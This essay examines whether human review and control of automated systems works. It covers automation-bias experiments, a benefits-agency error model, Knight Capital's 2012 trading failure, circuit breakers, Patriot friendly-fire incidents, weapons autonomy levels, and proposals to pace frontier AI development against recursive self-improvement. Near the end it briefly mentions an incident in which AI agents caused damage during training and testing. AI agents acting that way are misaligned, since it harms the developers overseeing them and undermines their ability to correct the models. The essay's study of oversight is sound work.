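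Mistakes are seldom equally bad. The original review would be worthwhile if each correction did a little more good than four of the new errors did harm. This might be true if the corrections restored income to people who had none and the new errors were small overpayments.

The agency also has to know which decisions are wrong. It can check a sum or a date of birth, but a judgment about fairness is much harder to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that European discrimination law relies heavily on context and judges' intuition, so it can be hard to say what an unbiased reviewer of job applications would have decided.

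### How people respond to wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. It tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

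On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers answered correctly 38 percent of the time. Caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion answered correctly 18.5 percent of the time, which is h in the model. Those shown a right suggestion answered correctly 72.9 percent of the time, which makes f 27.1 percent. At those rates, people are more accurate than a chatbot only if it is wrong more than about 59 percent of the time. Caseworkers still did better with the chatbot than without it, averaging 70 percent across all questions and all levels of chatbot accuracy, against 49 percent for the control group.

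Automation bias explains only part of the low h. Unaided caseworkers got 62 percent of these questions wrong, so many who accepted a wrong suggestion would have answered wrongly anyway. Automation bias is clearer on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75 percent to about 30 percent. Caseworkers also couldn't judge which chatbots were good. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. The agency's reviewers would probably do better because they specialise in one program, while these caseworkers advise people on a dozen or more.

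*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A clerk who opens only the files a program has flagged risks making errors of omission.

Experience offers reviewers some protection against being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Training doesn't fully protect reviewers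 either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions.

Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

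People who notice an error don't always act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only 21 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 17 percent when it was right. An agency that asks reviewers whether they spotted a problem will therefore overestimate how often they correct errors.

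### Selective overriding

Reviewers' own preferences can also determine which outputs they reject. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on this with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

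About a third of the professionals made their choices without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a discriminatory "generic" program that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. Participants followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they had. Those who chose without AI favoured women. The fair program removed this bias, while the discriminatory program turned it into a bias against women. Neither program removed a bias against Italians.

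When reviewers override good and bad advice equally often, their review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

However, when the program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias. They also conclude that participants overrode the fair program selectively, to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. That seems plausible, but participants' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no AI. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers' biases persist when they are given a fair program, but it doesn't show that the program makes those biases worse.

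In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions about when to override. An employer that introduces human review to prevent discrimination may therefore have to tell reviewers that this is its purpose.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that 528 people screening résumés followed AI recommendations much more than participants in the European experiment did. They had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. With no AI, or with one that favoured neither group, they chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI favoured a racial group, they favoured the same group up to 90 percent of the time. The researchers deliberately made the résumés similar in quality, so participants could follow the AI without choosing much weaker candidates,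 which may partly explain the difference between the experiments. Some participants followed the AI's bias even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

In at least one recruitment service, however, human review made the results fairer. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a program's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, while recruiters' selections from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand scored slightly higher, at 0.813, which suggests that the reviewers were fairer than the program to begin with.

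### When people improve on the machine

Machines can improve people's work much more easily than people can improve machines' work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

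*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed over 100 experiments, mostly with earlier kinds of AI. It found that people and AI working together performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The 2026 analysis found the same overall pattern with generative AI, in an almost entirely different set of studies. It also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

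A program that is right 98 percent of the time will usually be better than its reviewers, unless they have information it lacks. Staff at a child-maltreatment hotline had such information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how these staff used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. Staff followed incorrect scores less often than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that the tool had miscalculated inputs about families' previous history, while staff could look up the correct information.

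Later experiments suggest that this access matters a lot. The Los Angeles caseworkers saw only a question and a suggestion, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up, so they had to rely on memory to decide whether the chatbot was wrong. The hotline study is still limited evidence for human review. Following wrong scores less often than right ones shows that h is greater than f, but not that h is large enough when most scores are right.

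### Workload, rare errors, incentives and explanations

A small amount of extra work can change how often people override an AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent for the other workers. In a statistical model that included workers' other characteristics, the requirement did not change accuracy.

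The extra work therefore seems to have changed how readily the workers overrode the machine, but not how well they recognized its errors. If the benefits agency's manager requires a justification only for disagreements, total errors may fall, because the reviewers override too much. But some machine errors that reviewers would have corrected would remain, harming the claimants in those cases.

Whether workers caught an error depended more on its type than on the extra work. They caught 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 percent of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are also more likely to defer to a machine when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers may therefore help least with complicated claims, which are the ones agencies most want them to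 check.

Workers who distrusted AI were more accurate in this experiment because they missed fewer errors, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. When only one output in 50 is wrong, suspicious reviewers will mostly overturn correct decisions, so this result doesn't mean the benefits agency should hire sceptics. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly found that trust made people using a chatbot to answer questions more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

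Other experiments also used far more errors than a good program would make. The radiologists first saw 10 correct suggestions, meant to win their confidence, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Someone who has approved 49 correct files in a row probably pays less attention to the fiftieth, so laboratory estimates of h may be too high for real offices. Direct evidence is scarce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. Those reviewers were judging human work and had much else to assess.

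Paying reviewers for accuracy has had little effect so far. It can make them try harder, but it doesn't show them which outputs are wrong. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the top 10 percent, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, but the European professionals were also paid by results, and they rejected advice that would have earned them more.

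Explanations can help reviewers correct machine errors if the reviewers can check them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had help from GPT-4, an older language model. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis 30 percent of the time, while those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses repeated the wrong first choice 63 to 80 percent of the time.

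However, the model alone did better than any group of radiologists. Its step-by-step version was right in 80 percent of cases. Radiologists rejected about 70 percent of its wrong diagnoses, but also between 6 and 9 percent of its correct ones. Since the model still did better alone, they can have replaced at most about 37 percent of its wrong diagnoses with right ones. Knowing that a diagnosis is wrong is easier than finding the right one. A benefits clerk may have less trouble finding the right answer, because many claims have only two possible outcomes.

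Explanations don't reliably help in other settings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this comparison doesn't show an improvement over the machine alone.

### Remedies at the reviewer's desk

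**Judging before seeing the output.** A reviewer who decides first can't be influenced by the machine's answer or benefit from it. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who ignored the chatbot would have had an h of 38 percent, twice as high as before, but an f of 62 percent. Judging first therefore makes sense only if a disagreement leads to a closer look, rather than automatic acceptance of the reviewer's answer. None of the experiments above tested this. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software that gives some reason for doubt. The software's suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to.

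**Planted test cases**, which the Dutch data protection authority suggested, are the most direct way to measure h and f. They must include correct outputs as well as errors. Otherwise, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, people can score well just by being suspicious. Some of the correct outputs should look surprising.

The agency would need many more correct files than planted errors. With 200 errors, it could estimate h to within about 7 percentage points. But to tell whether f is above or below 1.2 percent, it would need to estimate f to within 0.3 points, which would take about 5,000 files whose decisions it knows to be right. Spread over 50 reviewers, that is 100 files each in a year, enough to judge the office but not any one reviewer. Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*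 that such testing takes a lot of resources, while a checklist, the simple alternative, may be ineffective. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the experiments above used them only to measure performance.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on whose decision stands when the two disagree. Suppose two reviewers at the agency each have the original rates and make mistakes independently.

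| Arrangement | h | f | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| One reviewer | 60% | 5% | 12,000 | 49,000 | 57,000 |
| Either of two can override | 84% | 9.75% | 16,800 | 95,550 | 98,750 |
| Both must agree to override | 36% | 0.25% | 7,200 | 2,450 | 15,250 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before a decision is changed makes the review useful instead of harmful. It also adds fairly little work, because the second reviewer sees only the 61,000 files that the first wants to change. But the calculation is optimistic, because two clerks with the same training may misread the same document in the same way, and a clerk who knows that a colleague wants to override a decision is no longer judging independently.

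The second reader can also be a machine. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case, using the average of scores from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure, and an error rate of one half is very high. Still, it is better evidence than any of these studies provides for having reviewers judge first or for adding a second human reader.

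Machines can also help human reviewers catch their own errors. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), language models helped researchers find mistakes in their decisions about which studies to include in a review. The researchers recommend the practice but say its effect still needs quantitative study.

### Review that does not improve accuracy

Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. This would rule out the benefits agency's original review. It also assumes that preventing harm is the only purpose of review, which other writers dispute. Wilson and colleagues' reasons for keeping a human in the process include accountability and reasoning that people can challenge. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness.

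A test of accuracy can't show that claimants are wrong to want a person to consider a refusal before it is made, or to want an official to be accountable for it.

But an agency that keeps reviewers for these reasons should say so, and not let the public believe they are there to catch errors. It should also publish how many additional wrong decisions they cause, which in the original example is 37,000 a year. Some of those decisions would affect claimants whose cases the program had decided correctly, and who might not think that human attention was worth the error.

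The reviewer must also fulfil the purpose the agency gives for the review. A clerk who has no time to read the file shows the claimant no particular respect and can't fairly be held responsible for the decision.

If the purpose of review is to protect dignity, the agency could limit it to refusals that would leave someone with nothing to live on, and let reviewers grant these claims but not refuse any. Any mistakes reviewers added would then be payments to people who weren't entitled to them. The agency could estimate the cost of these payments and ask the legislature whether it is willing to fund them.

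## Control of systems that act faster than people can judge

A reviewer with good judgment and full authority still has no control if the damage is done before they understand what is happening. The benefits clerks had a few minutes per file, but a trading program can send thousands of orders in a few seconds, and a missile may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond. Nobody can control such systems by judging each action as it happens, so people have to find more time or make their judgments at some other point.

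### The timing condition

A person can change an outcome only if they complete four tasks before the harm becomes irreversible. They must notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to know what would help, decide what to do, and do it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

A stop button shortens only the time to act, which is often the shortest of the four. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine works faster than we can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, applies the warning to modern weapons. Rosenbacke and colleagues count an intervention as control only if it comes in time to alter the outcome.

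Harm often accumulates gradually. The amount that occurs before someone stops the system is then

harm before the stop = rate of action × harm per action × delay

The delay runs from the start of the fault until the system stops, so it includes all four tasks. An organisation that knows the largest loss it could bear can use the formula to work out how long its staff have to stop the system. If they have two minutes and usually need twenty to diagnose a fault, watching the system more closely will not give them control of it.

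### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a technician forgot to update one computer. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

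One of Knight's programs divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. To add a new function, Knight reused a switch in the code that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without testing Power Peg again. In July 2012 a technician installed the new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

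When the market opened, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept buying and selling because it received no signal to stop. The program made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

That is about 89,000 trades a minute, with an average loss of about $115 on each. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute, though the loss did not build up evenly because it depended on what the unwanted shares were worth later. At that average rate, if Knight could have afforded to lose $50 million, its staff would have had about five minutes to stop the program.

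Senior employees noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they did not understand the cause. The account that held the unexplained shares also received shares from other sources. The monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The program kept trading while staff looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

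Knight also had no procedure for deciding when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Even if someone could have disconnected it, the firm would have had technical control but lacked institutional control.

Speed was only part of the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the program and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost anything. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

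Knight had also missed an earlier chance to check its systems. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its others could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

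### A slower fault at the benefits agency

A slow system can do as much harm as a fast one if its faults go unnoticed for long enough. The benefits agency makes about 2,740 decisions a day. A fault in its program would affect only about 86 decisions in 45 minutes, but about 82,000 in 30 days.

Suppose the fault makes the program wrongly refuse one claimant in a hundred, or about 820 people in 30 days. The agency can pay them what it owes, but some of the harm may already be permanent. If each of them would lose their home after 21 days without the money, the roughly 250 people refused in the first nine days would lose their homes before the agency found the fault.

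The agency had weeks to act and Knight had minutes, but both failed the timing condition. Nearly all of the agency's delay came before anyone noticed the fault, so faster reviewers would have made little difference. If staff had found and corrected the fault within three days, it would have affected about 8,200 decisions, and nobody would have gone without money long enough to lose their home.

### Slowing the system

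Slowing a system reduces the number of harmful actions it takes while people are thinking. The agency could hold every refusal for three days and look for unusual patterns before sending the letters. This would delay the answer for everyone it refuses, including those it refuses correctly. A trading firm would lose more from such a delay, because competitors would take the trades it wanted.

Organisations can also introduce new software gradually without slowing its operation, but this helps only if the system does its real work during the introduction. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. The trading programme that needed the code did not begin until 1 August, so the gradual installation revealed nothing.

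### Setting limits in advance

Pre-set limits work at the machine's speed because a person has already made the decision. A firm can cap its losses, a city can restrict driverless cars to certain streets, and the benefits agency can set a maximum number of refusals per day.

Knight had such a limit, set at $2 million for the account that collected the unexplained shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end of the incident, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that automatically blocked further orders would have stopped the program after about a second, when the loss might have been around $170,000.

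A limit also blocks some actions that people would have wanted. A trading firm may reach a low cap on a busy day when nothing is wrong, and a daily maximum on refusals could force a benefits agency to pay ineligible claimants. If this happens often, managers will probably raise the limit until it no longer protects anyone.

Limits also cover only the problems their designers anticipated. Knight blocked orders priced more than 9.5 percent worse than the best available in the market. This would catch someone who typed an extra zero, but it did not stop a program from making millions of trades at ordinary prices. The limit also did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders.

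### Halting automatically

An automatic halt stops the whole system when it detects a sign of trouble, so people can investigate without the harm growing. Stock exchanges have used halts for decades. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 600 points within minutes and then recovered most of them. The halts in force in the United States did not trigger because they required a larger fall. A separate mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and began to recover when trading resumed.

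The five-second pause was too short for anyone to understand the crash. It apparently helped because it gave buyers, many of them also computer programs, a chance to return. An automatic halt can therefore limit harm without giving people time to judge what is happening.

The rules that US regulators approved in 2012, and later made permanent, allow more time:

| What sets off the halt | What happens |
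|---|---|
| A share's price reaches a band around its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. For most large companies' shares the band is 5 percent either way, and it widens near the close. | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, or later 13 percent | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
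| The S&P 500 falls 20 percent | All share trading stops for the rest of the day |

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. But it would not have helped Knight, whose orders pushed some prices up and others down. Exchanges designed it to protect the market as a whole, and a single firm can ruin itself without moving the index by 7 percent.

Trading halts prevent people from trading when they may most want to, and they can cause the panic they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when prices fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when they fell 7 percent. Prices reached both limits twice in four days. As prices neared the first limit, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the rule that same week.

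Stopping must also be safe. A trading program that stops leaves the firm with the shares it already holds. A car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash, and a ship that switches off its missile defence during an attack may sink.

### Making actions reversible

Making a system's actions reversible gives people more time before the harm becomes permanent, without slowing the system down. The agency could tell claimants that it intended to stop their payments but keep paying them for another 30 days. If it found the fault in that time, nobody would have missed a payment. However, it would also pay an extra month to everyone whose benefits it was right to stop, and it might never recover that money.

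Reversal can also harm people who relied on the original action. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from earlier prices. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the loss on the rest. Someone who bought a share from Knight at a fair price might already have sold it. Markets would also work badly if traders could undo any mistake that was large enough.

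### The Patriot shootings

A crew defending against missiles can't use most of these options. They can't slow the incoming missile or call back an interceptor that has hit its target, and halting the defence might kill them. They have to rely mainly on limits set in advance and whatever judgment they have time to exercise.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

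The crew met the timing condition in the narrow sense that they had time to refuse. But most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to check, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust it. Waiting might also have killed them if the object had really been a missile aimed at their radar.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to the analyst Paul Scharre, commanders had by then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were. The standby order should have given people more time, but it failed because the officer did not realise that the system would fire on its own once the launchers were ready.

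The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. They were a reasonable choice for such attacks, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Nearly everything a Patriot crew saw was therefore friendly, and even a very low rate of false alarms could lead to deaths. The board recommended that operators be more involved.

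### Whether a pre-set limit is human control

People who count a pre-set limit as human control can point out that a person chose it with time to think and for reasons they could explain. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that exchanges set their rules for halting trading while everyone is calm so that nobody has to decide in a panic. An officer who must decide within a minute may exercise less judgment than one who spent a month deciding where a weapon could operate.

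Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a more precise version of this argument, by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen in those situations without that order. A commander can meet this standard without watching the weapon after launch.

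But the person who sets the limit has to judge before the facts are known. Commanders can be confident that their order will have the intended result only if the battlefield resembles what they expected. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to destroy, which is long enough for the enemy to move a radar next to a school. The Harpy is slow enough for a person to intervene, but once it is in autonomous mode, nobody has to check again.

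Amoroso and Tamburrini's answer is that the required degree of control should depend on the weapon and its use. They think the human part must always do three things: prevent the disasters that a malfunctioning weapon could cause, leave someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

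| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for targets people chose during planning, or in places such as the high seas or deserts where no civilians are present |
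| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems that fire at objects such as incoming shells |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within limits set beforehand | Not allowed, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is really a person's |

States would have to agree on a rule for each exception, covering what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Otherwise, level 1 or 2 would apply. Ship-mounted Phalanx guns and Israel's Iron Dome could qualify for level 4 when they protect people from shells and missiles. But Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that as attacking weapons get faster, the human veto at level 4 may become an illusion.

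Amoroso and Tamburrini are sceptical about relying on limits alone, which they call "boxed autonomy". If an officer fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that they don't all hit the same one, the officer has still chosen the targets. But Britain's Brimstone missile could also search for targets within a box an operator had drawn on a map. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the missile then chooses the targets, though they call this a borderline case. The Royal Air Force found that the original version, which had only this mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

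This approach handles the difference between Phalanx and the Harpy well, but the Patriot is harder. A Patriot that fires only at missiles would seem to qualify for level 4 because it attacks objects, not people. But the Tornado's crew died because the computer misclassified their aircraft, so the safety of an exception for weapons that attack only objects depends on how reliably the weapon recognises them. The rule would also have to account for how many friendly aircraft are nearby, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's questions about where a weapon operates allow for this.

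A pre-set limit seems to give people control over how much a system does, but usually not over which particular things it does. That would have been enough for Knight, because a firm that caps its losses cares only about the total. But limiting a weapon to killing ten people would not make any of those deaths the result of someone's judgment. Whether a limit is sufficient therefore depends on the purpose of control, and on whether people check that the facts the limit was based on still hold.

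### What speed may do to the operator

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme relies on people to choose, approve or veto well. Schwarz, writing about AI-supported weapons that still involve a person at some stage, doubts that people can do this, because fast systems also weaken the operator's moral judgment.

She distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning, which we use for difficult decisions, from automatic reasoning, which we use for routine ones. When we reason automatically, we ignore doubt, fit scraps of information into a familiar story and overlook missing evidence. She argues that the faster a system works, the more its operator relies on automatic reasoning. Operators could in principle learn when to resist a machine's suggestion, but they need time to understand how it behaves, which each software update may change.

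The machine's suggestions also make action seem urgent. The US Army designed its ATLAS system to help tank crews find, identify and attack targets three times as fast as they could by hand. ATLAS lists objects of interest, and the crew choose among them. Such a list is unlikely to include the option of showing mercy, or of deciding that a lawful target is not worth attacking. Schwarz adds that operators may know enough about a commander's background and prejudices to judge whether to challenge a doubtful order, but they seldom know anything comparable about a program.

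Schwarz concludes that soldiers may lose moral skills because they no longer practise them. This is plausible, since people lose other skills that way, but she supports it mainly with research on automation bias and on how people attribute intelligence to machines, which concerns single decisions. To show a lasting decline, researchers would have to follow operators over months or years and compare them with soldiers who do similar work without such systems. A machine that handles routine tasks might also give operators more time to think about difficult ones, unless the army uses the time saved to attack more targets.

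If Schwarz is right, adding an approval step to a fast system will achieve less than its designers expect, because the person approving has adapted to the machine's pace. Limits set in advance would partly avoid this problem, since the people who set them work at their own speed. But these people would probably be former operators, and they too would need to have had a chance to develop moral judgment. Schwarz still thinks meaningful human control is useful as a legal idea, because it guarantees a minimum of human involvement and counters the notion that full autonomy is inevitable.

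### The pace of AI development

The timing condition also applies to the companies that build AI, though over months instead of seconds. These companies use their models to help develop new ones, so people need to find any dangerous flaw in a model before that model helps build a more capable successor.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two figures for each new generation of AI. The first, "time to build", runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, "time to check", is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided in advance. They do not call the second figure "time to understand", because understanding may never be complete, and a review that finishes on time can still be wrong.

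Neither figure shows that a model is safe, and a review that takes longer than training does not necessarily mean that control has been lost. The greater concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems in the last one. Companies would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks they must complete before the next important step. They could cheat by starting the building clock late or making the review too narrow, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to eventually keep both clocks. Until then, a company could publish its own figures without waiting for its competitors.

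Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model could help develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

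Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes the wait as experimental, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

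The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI might go through six more generations after it begins to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

Whether any of these periods is long enough depends on how long checking takes, which Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish. In the OpenAI incident, about two months passed between the first signs of trouble and the audit that revealed their significance. A 14-day wait would have ended long before the audit, but a wait of 60 to 90 days might have been just enough. One incident can't establish the right number, and some problems may take much longer to find. A rule that requires companies to complete certain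 checks would adapt to these differences better than a fixed number of days, but it is also easier to dispute. A rule could combine the two, with the fixed wait as a minimum.

A wait also does nothing about harm that happens before it starts or outside the research it covers. OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing, not while building a successor.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would give large companies an advantage over small ones. Sacks argued that large companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. This is a serious objection to mandatory audits and resident evaluators, which could cost a small firm as much as a large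 one, but a weaker objection to the wait, which would apply only to much stronger models that help to build the next. Legislators could exempt small models such as one that sorts invoices, although the largest companies would probably try to influence which models were exempt. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

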